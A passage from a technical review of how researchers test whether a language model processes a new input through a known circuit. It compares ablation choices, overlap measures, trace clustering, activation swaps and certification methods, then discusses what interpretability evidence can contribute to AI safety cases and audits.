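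Circuits for calculation were similar whether the models read the sums as numerals or as words, but they differed from the circuits for spelling out the same sums without solving them. Kisako and colleagues conclude that these models process language and arithmetic in largely separate circuits. The conclusion is based on more than one threshold and on measures besides overlap, but all the circuits come from one search method, EAP-IG, with activations from corrupted inputs.

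## Testing whether a new input uses the same circuit

Analysts can test in four ways whether a new input uses a circuit they found on other inputs. They can run the old circuit on the new input and compare its output with the full model's. They can extract a circuit from the new input and measure its overlap with the old one. They can trace how the model processed the new input and check whether the trace resembles a known group of traces. Or they can swap activations between an old input and the new one and check whether the model still behaves as they would predict from the circuit.

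All four tests inherit choices from the circuit search and add more of their own:

| Test | Inherited choices | Added choices |
|---|---|---|
| Old circuit on the new input | Ablation, reference inputs, metric, and the threshold that set the circuit's size | The score that counts as a pass |
| Overlap with a new circuit | The same ones, for both circuits | Whether to count nodes or edges, and how much overlap is enough |
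| Trace in a known cluster | The threshold for the trace | How to measure the distance between traces, and where a cluster ends |
| Swapped activations | The circuit's components and token positions, and the metric | Which activations should be interchangeable |

### Running the old circuit on the new input

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the published IOI circuit on two kinds of longer sentence. Their DoubleIO sentences mention Mary again before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice. TripleIO sentences mention her three times. The circuit did much better than the full model, although it should fail on both kinds if it works by rejecting the repeated name.

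| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The ablation causes these high scores. The circuit includes paths from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary", because "Mary" occurs only once in the sentences that Wang and colleagues used to find the circuit. Mean ablation therefore removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated, and the later heads mostly suppress "John". Head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. An analyst who required a score of at least 0.85, with no upper limit, would have concluded that the circuit transfers.

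Even a score close to 1 doesn't show that two inputs share a mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this with a dataset that mixes two tasks, addition (such as "10 + 50 =") and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "the key is in box A, the cup is in box B" and must say what one of the boxes contains. The researchers searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges.

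| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An even mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It appears to combine two mechanisms. Since all three circuits are the same size, the mixed one contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it does as well on addition as that circuit does. The 5% limit probably allowed the addition circuit to include many edges that addition doesn't need.

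The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing for example the number of people in an IOI sentence or which box the question is about. For variants $i$ and $j$, they measured how much worse the circuit from $i$ does on $j$ than $j$'s own circuit:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Here $f$ is faithfulness, $C_i$ is the circuit found on variant $i$, and $D_j$ is the set of test sentences for variant $j$. They counted a transfer as failed if this shortfall exceeded the variation from resampling the test sentences.

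| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 136 pairs cover three models, and about three quarters of the pairs are from entity binding. Among these, the largest losses in faithfulness depend on position. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the last box.

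A one-way transfer can mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two partly overlap. Makou and colleagues attributed a similar asymmetry between rare and common words to circuit size, but size can't explain this one because every circuit here had 5% of the edges.

These counts also depend on the rule for failure. Using more than 200 test sentences per variant would reduce the variation from resampling, so some small shortfalls would become failures. The rule also doesn't fail circuits that score too high, so the IOI circuit's 1.29 on DoubleIO would count as a successful transfer.

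### Errors and worst cases

Average scores can hide the inputs that matter most to an auditor. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* generated 100,000 IOI sentences, and GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in only 884 of them. The paper checked how often the published circuit makes the same choice as the model, separately for sentences the model gets right and wrong.

| Ablation | Faithfulness | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
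|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |

Under mean ablation, the circuit gives the right answer on 84.8% of the sentences that the model gets wrong, yet the two still agree on about 98.8% of all sentences. Under resample ablation, the circuit has lower faithfulness but reproduces more of the model's errors. This is partly because it is wrong more often in general, since it also picks the wrong name on 8.8% of the sentences that the model gets right.

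The model tends to make errors when the two names are nearly tied, where a small disturbance can change its choice. The researchers therefore compared errors with correct answers for which the two names were equally close. On IOI, the circuits still reproduced correct answers more often than errors.

To find what the circuit was missing, they searched for attention heads at particular token positions that restored the errors while preserving the correct answers. Adding 63 of these head-position nodes raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on 26,000 held-out sentences, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced 17–41% of the errors. Shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%, so the added nodes do more than make the circuit err more often.

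Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced it with the corresponding information for "snack", the extended circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 sentences whose errors it had newly reproduced. The object influences which name the circuit predicts in these sentences, although it has no role in the simple account of IOI.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, had already found signs of this while looking for the inputs on which published circuits fail worst. For each of three tasks, they measured the KL divergence between model and circuit on a million pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. In one version of the test, they combined clean and corrupted inputs freely. In the other, they matched them as in the original datasets, so that an IOI pair had the same place and object.

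| Task | Mean, matched | Maximum, matched | Mean, free | Maximum, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

In the matched IOI test, 99% of pairs had a divergence below 2.49, but the highest divergence was more than three times that. Many of the sentences with the highest divergence look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model answers "Stephen", but the circuit answers "Jacob". The corrupted sentence for this pair also contained the name Jacob, which may have contributed to the circuit's answer.

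Free pairing is a harsher test. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it on the grounds that the published explanation of IOI doesn't depend on the place or the object. However, an unrelated corrupted input supplies more false information. In seven of the ten worst cases for Python documentation, the corrupted input was the same function definition, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the clean input didn't contain it. This looks like the spoofing that Li and Janson describe, so the errors may come more from the replacement than from the circuit.

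In IOI, the sentences on which the circuit did worst often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They didn't identify those parts, but the later experiment with "snack" makes it plausible that the object has some influence.

They also worked out how many inputs an analyst must test to limit the share of bad cases. In the simplest version, the largest of $n$ independently drawn divergences is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with probability

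$$1 - 0.99^n$$

A sample of 299 inputs is enough to say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of inputs from the same source stay within the largest observed divergence. This limit does not cover the remaining 1% or inputs from a different source, which same-circuit claims are often about.

### Extracting a circuit from the new input

Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on DoubleIO and TripleIO. Both new circuits contain all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original, plus 10 edges for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO that carry information about the repeated "Mary". The overlaps with the original are 110/120 = 0.92 and 110/130 = 0.85, which suggest almost the same circuit. Running the original on these sentences had given ratios of 1.29 and 2.59, which suggested a serious mismatch. The 10 edges missing for DoubleIO lower the overlap only slightly, but they determine whether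 the circuit detects that both names occur twice.

The high overlap isn't fully independent evidence, because the researchers built the new circuits by adding edges to the old one. But they also searched the whole model for other important heads and found that the same heads mattered.

An overlap test for a single new input requires a circuit for that input alone. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracts one for each of 1,000 inputs in six tasks, using five models with two to four billion parameters. For each input, the researchers kept the top 10% of components by EAP-IG score. They then defined the task's circuit as the components that appear for at least half of the inputs, and measured how much of each input's circuit falls inside it:

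$$\text{reuse} = \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Here $S$ is the task's circuit and $C_i$ is the circuit for input $i$. The median reuse was 88.6% for circuits made of heads and MLP layers, but 3.9% for circuits made of individual MLP neurons. An ordinary input from the task would therefore pass the overlap test with heads and MLP layers but fail it with individual neurons.

Passing at the coarser level isn't very informative, because the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. At that level, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, compared with 29.4 points for neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of those were MLP layers.

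Changing the search method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The researchers repeated the extraction with relevance patching, which scores components with a different backward calculation. For the same task, the relevance patching and EAP-IG circuits had an overlap of 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. An analyst who used one method for the old inputs and another for the new one could easily mistake the change of method for a change of circuit.

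Overlap is a poor way to tell circuits that transfer from ones that don't. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of variants that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Two random selections of 5% of the edges would overlap by about 0.03, so the medians for all three groups are far above chance.

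### Grading edges instead of including them

Part of the trouble with overlap is that every edge must be either in or out of the circuit. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) instead scores each edge by the average effect of ablating it, and calls the full list of scores a soft circuit. Sun compares two soft circuits by computing the rank correlation between their scores, which is 1 if both put all edges in the same order.

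He applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with 64 groups of sums defined by how many digits each number has. He had avoided setting a threshold for edges, but he still had to choose a minimum correlation to decide which groups use equivalent circuits. At 0.4, all 64 groups form one cluster. At 0.6 there are about five clusters, and close to 1 every group is separate.

Groups that correlate weakly can also end up in the same cluster through intermediate groups. At a threshold of 0.6, A and C share a cluster if each correlates with B at 0.65, even if they correlate with each other at only 0.4. And because the correlation counts every rank equally, it mostly reflects the order of the many edges that hardly affect the output.

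Sun found that when soft circuits differ, accuracy often differs too. At a threshold of 0.6, sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second number fall into different clusters. The model got 70% of sums right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but 47% when the two-digit number came first. A model that treated addition as commutative should do equally well on both. Sums of two six-digit numbers and sums of a six-digit and a seven-digit number also fall into different clusters, and the model's accuracy was 67% on the former and 22% on the latter.

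A model can use a different circuit for a new input without becoming less accurate. Sun tested the small model phi-1.5 on logical expressions with and without brackets. Brackets don't change the answer when an expression contains only "not", but the model used different circuits for the two forms, and adding brackets reduced its accuracy by 40%. Brackets can change the answer when the expression also contains "and". The model again used different circuits, but its accuracy hardly changed.

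In another experiment, Sun asked two larger models to judge statements about sports, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised both accuracy and the correlation between soft circuits. But he had divided the statements at random, so the higher correlation shows that the scores vary less between samples, not that the models handle different kinds of statement in the same way. All these results are correlational, so they don't establish that unstable circuits cause errors.

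### Placing a single trace in a known cluster

A trace follows the computation on one input backwards from the answer. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced a tracing method called ACC++ that needs only one run of the model and no corrupted input. It explains why a head attends from one token to another. Before the model converts them to attention weights, the head's attention scores have the form

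$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens, and $\Omega$ is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. A standard decomposition splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$. Each residual-stream vector is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so the score splits into one contribution for every combination of component and direction. Franco and colleagues call these contributions signals.

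ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them one by one until the weight drops below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the trace, and the method repeats the process for the heads they came from. Suppose the attention weight is 0.6, and removing one signal lowers it to 0.3 and removing a second lowers it to 0.1. With a threshold of 0.35 the trace includes one signal, and with a threshold of 0.15 it includes both. The method avoids patching but still needs a threshold, which the researchers list as a limitation because they set it by a rule of thumb. Removing a signal amounts to zero ablation within the attention calculation.

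The researchers traced IOI sentences that the models answered correctly and grouped the traces by the Jaccard overlap of their edges, counting two edges as the same only if they used the same direction. In GPT-2 small, the traces formed two clusters, one for each order of the two names. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small clusters that followed the wording of the templates. The analyst also has to choose how far apart two traces can be before they are put in separate clusters.

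The two GPT-2 clusters share many components, including name mover head 9.9, but this head receives very different signals in each. When the right name comes second, several heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. When the right name comes first, head 9.9 responds to more general cues about sentence structure. A language model generated these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive, but they measured the difference between the signals directly. Comparing only the heads would classify these sentences as using the same circuit, even though their signals put them in separate clusters.

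The researchers found a similar pattern in a multilingual model, where traces for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by name order and then by language.

A new input always has a nearest cluster, even if it resembles none of them, so the analyst must set a maximum distance to reject any input. The IOI clusters also contain only sentences the model answered correctly, so they don't show what a trace looks like when the model errs.

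*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* clusters inputs by their edge scores. The clusters separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other. For the other pairs, the clusters' circuits weren't consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups, so clustering can miss subtler differences. The paper also leaves open how to assign a new input to an existing cluster.

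### Swapping activations between inputs

Swapping activations between two inputs tests whether those activations play the same role in both. Suppose the new sentence is "After Mary and John went to the park, John handed a ball to". If the model uses the IOI circuit here, certain heads should encode that "John" is repeated. The analyst can replace those heads' activations with ones from an old sentence in which "John" is also repeated, and the model's answer should remain "Mary".

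This result alone is weak evidence, because the answer would also stay the same if those heads had no effect on the new sentence. The analyst therefore needs another swap, with activations from a sentence in which "Mary" is repeated. If the heads do the same job in both sentences, the answer should now change to "John". Researchers call this an interchange intervention. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso classify resample ablation as one kind, but it usually replaces activations outside the circuit, whereas this test replaces activations inside it.

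The result depends on where the analyst makes the swap. Head 9.9 copies the right name whichever name comes first, so swapping its output between the two kinds of sentence would probably succeed. Swapping the signals it receives might fail, because those signals differ between the two kinds. Makou and colleagues' successful swaps between rare and common words came late in the network, so they also leave open whether the earlier steps differ.

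*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* used related swaps to explain why the published IOI circuit did not reproduce the model's errors. The researchers took the signal that normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name and copied it from the extended circuit into the published one. The published circuit then chose the same wrong name as the model on 120 of the 137 sentences, so the name movers could produce the error once they received the altered signal. Both runs used the same sentence, so the swap compared two circuits rather than two inputs. A swap between different inputs is harder because the analyst has to match token positions and decide in advance which activations carry the same information. It can also put the model in a state that neither input would produce.

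### Circuits that are too large or too small

The circuit's size can decide the result of a test before the analyst looks at the new input. Suppose a model's output is the sum of contributions from parts P, Q and R. On every input tested, P contributes 1.0, Q contributes 0.4 and R contributes 0.05. A new input, X, gets the same contributions. Another new input, Y, gets 1.0 from P, nothing from Q and 0.6 from R, so the model handles Y differently. The analyst uses the tested inputs to choose the circuit, sets every other part to zero, and requires the circuit to recover 85% of the output.

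| Threshold | Circuit | Recovered on tested inputs and X | Recovered on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | P, Q, R | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | P, Q | 97% | 63% |
| 0.5 | P | 69% | 63% |

X passes and Y fails only at the middle threshold. The loose threshold of 0.01 lets Y pass even though the model handles it differently, and at 0.5 the test is so strict that X fails even though the model handles it exactly as before.

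The strict threshold's mistake is easy to notice because the tested inputs fail too. The loose threshold gives perfect scores throughout, so the analyst can detect its mistake only by running the circuit on inputs that the model is known to handle differently. The addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passes this check because it fails on entity binding, but a circuit of the same size from the mixed dataset succeeds on both tasks.

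Five per cent of the edges is about 1,600 in GPT-2 small but roughly 80,000 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a fixed percentage doesn't determine how large a circuit should be. For circuits made of whole components, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that median reuse rises from 88.6% to 98.0% when each input's circuit grows from 10% to 30% of the model. At 30%, nearly every input appears to use the task's circuit, partly because less of the model is left outside it.

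A circuit can be large enough to reproduce almost all of a model's correct answers and still leave out what produces most of its errors. One IOI circuit in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* has 6,498 edges, a fifth of GPT-2 small's graph. Under mean ablation, it makes the same choice as the model on 99.1% of the sentences the model gets right, but on only 41.7% of those the model gets wrong.

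## What a same-circuit claim has to state and how to check it

A developer who claims that a new input runs through a known circuit usually wants to conclude that the model will treat that input like those already tested. Whether this follows depends partly on what a circuit is. The evidence so far supports three views: a circuit exists only relative to a specification, a model has a stable core that each search finds imperfectly, and many different circuits are equally valid.

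### Three readings of the evidence

If a circuit exists only relative to a specification, a claim that two circuits are the same has to name the graph, the ablation and its reference inputs, the metric, the threshold and the search method. The compiled model X-Proportion provides the best argument for this view. Its whole program is known, yet the edge that carries positions belongs to the circuit under zero ablation and not under resample ablation, so knowing more about the model wouldn't settle which answer is right. Sheng and Fu add that when researchers identify different heads with two kinds of corrupted IOI sentence, the model's behaviour isn't enough to tell whether the difference lies in the mechanism or in what each sentence leaves unchanged.

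Some results count against this view because they hardly change with the specification. When Makou and colleagues moved ACDC's threshold one step up or down, the circuits grew or shrank by a factor of two to three, but transfer efficiency changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. An auditor who adopts this view also has no way to judge an input that passes under one specification and fails under another.

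On the stable-core view, a single search gives a noisy estimate of the circuit, so the analyst should repeat it and keep the edges that recur, for instance by majority vote. In the copying experiment of Makou and colleagues, 57–82% of the edges common to all five word-frequency conditions appeared in every repeated extraction, compared with 1–2% of the edges found in only one condition. Part of this gap is to be expected, because an edge found in all five conditions has to be easy to find. But the common edges also make sense as a mechanism, since they include 85–100% of a well-known copying circuit, in which one head records which token came before each position and a later head uses that record to find an earlier match and copy what followed.

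This core can't do the task alone. It recovers 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Makou and colleagues make up the missing accuracy by adding edges found in at least three of the five conditions, but "at least three" is another threshold. Repeated runs also reveal a core only for the specification the analyst repeats. On the same task, EAP and EAP-IG produced circuits that overlapped with ACDC's by just 0.28–0.60.

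The many-circuits view has an exact example in a toy network by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six parts. It combines the parts with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

The duplicates cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ reproduces this. So does $\{v_2, v_4\}$, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. The two circuits share no parts, and neither contains a smaller circuit that works. Both match the network on every possible input, so matching the network's output can't show that either one is the mechanism. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they searched GPT-2 small for IOI circuits from 20 random seeds, without any penalty for overlap.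 The circuits had 987 edges on average, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the model does not have many independent mechanisms. The 11 edges shared by all the circuits found with the overlap penalty were over 90% accurate by themselves. Removing any two edges of the three-edge circuit from the full model lowered its accuracy to about 31%, worse than guessing between two names. If the rest of the network contained many complete alternative circuits, they should have kept the model working. Even when several circuits are valid, a test is informative if it rejects inputs that the model handles differently, and an analyst can measure how often it does.

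The three views conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues call their two circuits valid because both work under zero ablation, and Makou and colleagues found their core with resampling. Neither result can be interpreted without its specification, so the relative view has the strongest support of the three.

### From the same circuit to the same behaviour

Even a complete and correct same-circuit claim doesn't guarantee the same behaviour on a new input, because the circuit may leave out a part that was constant on all the tested inputs but changes on the new one.

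Suppose a model's output is B × G. B is 1 on a clean input and −1 on its corrupted partner. G is −1 if the input contains an instruction to give the opposite answer, and 1 otherwise. None of the tested inputs or their partners contains the instruction, so G is always 1. Mean and resample ablation both replace this 1 with another 1, so G's measured effect is exactly zero. No positive threshold would keep G, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that. The resulting circuit is {B}, with a faithfulness of 1.

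A new input now contains the instruction. B is still 1, so the circuit looks just as it did before, but the model's output is −1. Running the old circuit on the new input may or may not reveal the problem, depending on which value replaces G:

| Input | Model's output | Circuit's output, G from the tested average | Circuit's output, G from the input's own partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 1 | 1 | 1 |
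| New | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If the analyst ablates with the average from the tested inputs, the mismatch between the circuit and the model is obvious. But if the analyst builds a corrupted partner for the new input and leaves the instruction in it, the circuit matches the model perfectly. The input then passes the same-circuit test even though it gets the opposite answer. Zero ablation would have identified G from the start, along with every other constant part that the behaviour depends on.

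Real experiments can miss components in a similar way. In the copying task of Makou and colleagues, the prompts have 21 tokens, and the clean and corrupted versions differ only in the last five. The model reads from left to right, so all activations at the first 16 tokens are the same in both runs. Resampling therefore can't detect a component that contributes only at those 16 tokens, even though they affect the answer.

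A part can also matter on familiar inputs but not on new ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied many small transformers trained to classify sequences of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: that a sequence has as many opening as closing brackets, or that the brackets nest properly. The sequence ")(" satisfies only the first. All the models classified familiar data perfectly but behaved differently on unfamiliar sequences. The effects of ablation on the two kinds of data were only weakly correlated, so even the right circuit for familiar data may not be enough to predict behaviour on new data. However, simple features of the attention patterns on familiar data could reveal which rule a model would follow, even when the model didn't directly use those patterns to apply the rule. An analyst may therefore be able to predict behaviour without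 having the right circuit.

### A checking procedure

An analyst can guard against many of these problems by doing the following in order:

1. Fix the specification before seeing the new input. This includes the source of the replacement values and a pass mark with both an upper and a lower limit, such as a logit difference within 0.5 of the model's. Mahale even drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.
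2. List the alternatives that a competent colleague could defend, with a source for each, as his filing criterion requires. Include at least one ablation that can detect constant parts.
3. Test at edge level, so that connections outside the circuit can't help it.
4. Run random circuits of the same size on the new input. If they pass too, the circuit's pass means little. Random edges often form no working path, so a connected circuit for another task is a harder comparison.
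5. Run the test on inputs that the model is known to handle differently. That knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the test, such as the direct ablations that Makou and colleagues ran on their two-rule models.
6. Judge each input separately as well as the average.
7. Report the share of specifications under which the new input passes, broken down by each choice, along with any specifications that failed to produce a circuit.

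The final report should also say which kind of circuit the analyst extracted and how they compared it with others, as Sheng and Fu recommend.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose an analyst checks an IOI circuit this way. The test passes 90% of the sentences that the model is known to handle alike and 50% of those it is known to handle differently. Before testing a new sentence, the analyst thinks it equally likely to belong to either group. If it passes, the probability that the model handles it alike is

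$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.64$$

The pass has raised the probability only from 50% to 64%. A failure would be more informative, lowering it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. The result also depends on the starting probability. If the analyst thinks only one in ten unusual sentences gets the normal treatment, a pass raises the probability from 10% to 17%.

To make a pass more convincing, the analyst has to lower the 50% rate at which differently handled sentences pass the test. If that rate were 5%, a pass would raise even odds to 95%. Estimating the rate takes a decent sample. Ten passes among 20 such sentences are compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%, which puts the 64% probability after a pass between 55% and 77%. The sentences should also resemble the new one, because a test that rejects arithmetic may still accept an IOI sentence that the model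 handles slightly differently.

Suppose the analyst tests the new sentence under 24 specifications, which combine two ablations, three metrics, two search methods and two thresholds, and it passes under 15. The nine failures count as evidence too. If the tests were independent, each pass would multiply the odds of the claim by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and the 15 passes together by about 6,700. Each failure would multiply the odds by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so all 24 results together would divide them by about 290. A sentence that the model handles alike should pass about 22 of 24 independent tests and a differently handled one about 12, so 15 is closer to what the analyst would expect from a different mechanism.

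Both calculations are wrong because the specifications aren't independent. They test the same sentence on the same model and share most of their settings. Suppose all 12 specifications with resampling pass, but only three of the 12 with mean ablation do. The 12 passes could have a single cause, such as a corrupted partner that contains the same unusual instruction as the new sentence. Adding 12 more resampling specifications with slightly different thresholds might raise the share from 15 of 24 (63%) to 27 of 36 (75%) without adding real evidence. Mahale calls his specifications "a designed grid, not an independent sample" and computes no p-values across them.

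The analyst can instead treat the whole grid as one test. They could decide in advance that a sentence passes if at least 15 specifications agree, then apply this rule to the sentences whose treatment is known. If 80% of the sentences handled alike pass, along with 40% of those handled differently, then a pass raises the probability that a new sentence is handled alike from 50% to 67%. The breakdown by ablation is still worth reporting because it shows where to look for a part that the circuit has left out.

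### What certification offers

Some recent methods replace part of this testing with a mathematical guarantee. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that small edits to a dataset won't greatly change the circuit found with it. They run a search 1,000 times, each time deleting every example with probability $p$. A component enters the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share $c$ of the runs. If it is neither included nor excluded that consistently, the method leaves it undecided and omits it. The guarantee then covers up to

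$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - c)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of examples, with 99.9% confidence.

If someone changes $r$ examples, a run deletes all of them with probability $p^r$, and the change then has no effect on that run. A component's share of the runs can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$, and the formula gives the largest $r$ for which the share stays at one half or more. With $c$ = 0.95 and $p$ = 0.6, $r$ is 1, and changing one example could lower a component's share from 95% to 55%. The component would keep its majority, but repeating the whole procedure could leave it undecided and drop it. The paper's theorem is that the decision itself can't change, which is more than this argument proves.

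For ResNet-101, an image classifier with 3,840 channels in the graph, the guarantee covers one edit to a set of 50 images. For GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, it covers 8 to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts, depending on the task. The larger figures require deleting nearly all the prompts in each run. At $p$ = 0.99, a run keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of runs would keep none unless the software prevents it.

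Certification made the circuits smaller. On IOI, the certified circuit reached full accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while the ordinary search needed 30%. But an accurate circuit can still disagree with the model. On a set of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, ResNet-101 classified 7% correctly and its certified circuits 94%. The circuits therefore disagreed with the model on at least 87% of the photographs, which makes them a poor guide to what the model does with a new one. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that is biased towards that class scores well.

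The guarantee also assumes a fixed search method, metric and ablation, so it doesn't address disagreement between specifications. Nor is a circuit's stability evidence that the model uses it on any particular input. Adding a new input to the dataset is a single edit, so no certified component can lose its majority, even if the model handles that input in a completely different way.

Hadad and colleagues certify something closer to what an auditor needs. They fix a circuit and prove that its output stays within a set tolerance of the model's for every input in a small region. To do this, they join the network and the circuit so that both receive the same input, then use verification software to bound the largest possible difference between their outputs. They compared circuits found with this guarantee to circuits that an ordinary search had checked only on sample images:

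| Images | Parts in the network | Largest change to each input value | Ordinary circuits that stayed faithful | Average size, ordinary | Average size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 19% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 47% | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28% | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Runways | 8 filters | 0.005 | 10% | 5.8 | 6.8 |

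All the certified circuits stayed faithful throughout the region, and they needed only a few more parts. Certification would also detect an omitted part such as G if G changed somewhere in the region. Hadad and colleagues can also certify a circuit against a continuous range of replacement activations, instead of a single choice such as zeros or averages. Only 33–63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages stayed within the tolerance over that range.

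Certification is limited by the size of the network and by how far the inputs can vary. These networks have at most 72 parts. Finding a certified circuit took about ten minutes for the digits and 50 for the photographs, compared with less than a second for an ordinary one. When the researchers allowed changes of 0.05 for the digits, none of the ordinary circuits stayed faithful, and the certified ones kept 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average. A guarantee over a wider region may therefore require nearly the whole network. A sentence with a new instruction is much further from the tested sentences than these images are from each other. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a much stronger goal, a proof that a system's behaviour has a desired property on every input from a given distribution, but the examples so far are toy models.

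### What safety cases and audits require

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts evidence about internal mechanisms, especially for explaining why a behaviour is safe or unsafe. It requires the evidence to be independent, recent, reproducible and representative, and to have adequate coverage. For a circuit, reproducibility would mean that a second analyst reaches a compatible result, and recency would mean that someone repeats the analysis after the developer retrains the model. The coverage and representativeness requirements are harder to meet, because a same-circuit claim is most useful for inputs unlike the tested ones.

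Anthropic researchers raised that difficulty in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024. They wrote that an interpretability analysis can support a safety case only if it holds outside the data used to develop it. Features they had found using only text also responded to images, which is encouraging, but they called this evidence very preliminary. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting such failures to generalise as a significant challenge.

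Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, report that the field has no widely enforced standard for checking its experiments. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found both partly right, but the first two had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues propose that auditors check whether a study used random or shuffled models as a baseline, data kept out of the original analysis, several sets of prompts, and interventions that test necessity or sufficiency. They also want a public platform for replications and negative results, which could lead to more detailed guidelines. They warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

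None of these documents treats a shared mechanism as sufficient evidence of safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says such findings can suggest tests of whether a safeguard works against other attacks or in other versions of a model, but can't certify the model as a whole. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, recommends combining interpretability with other safety measures because the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested.

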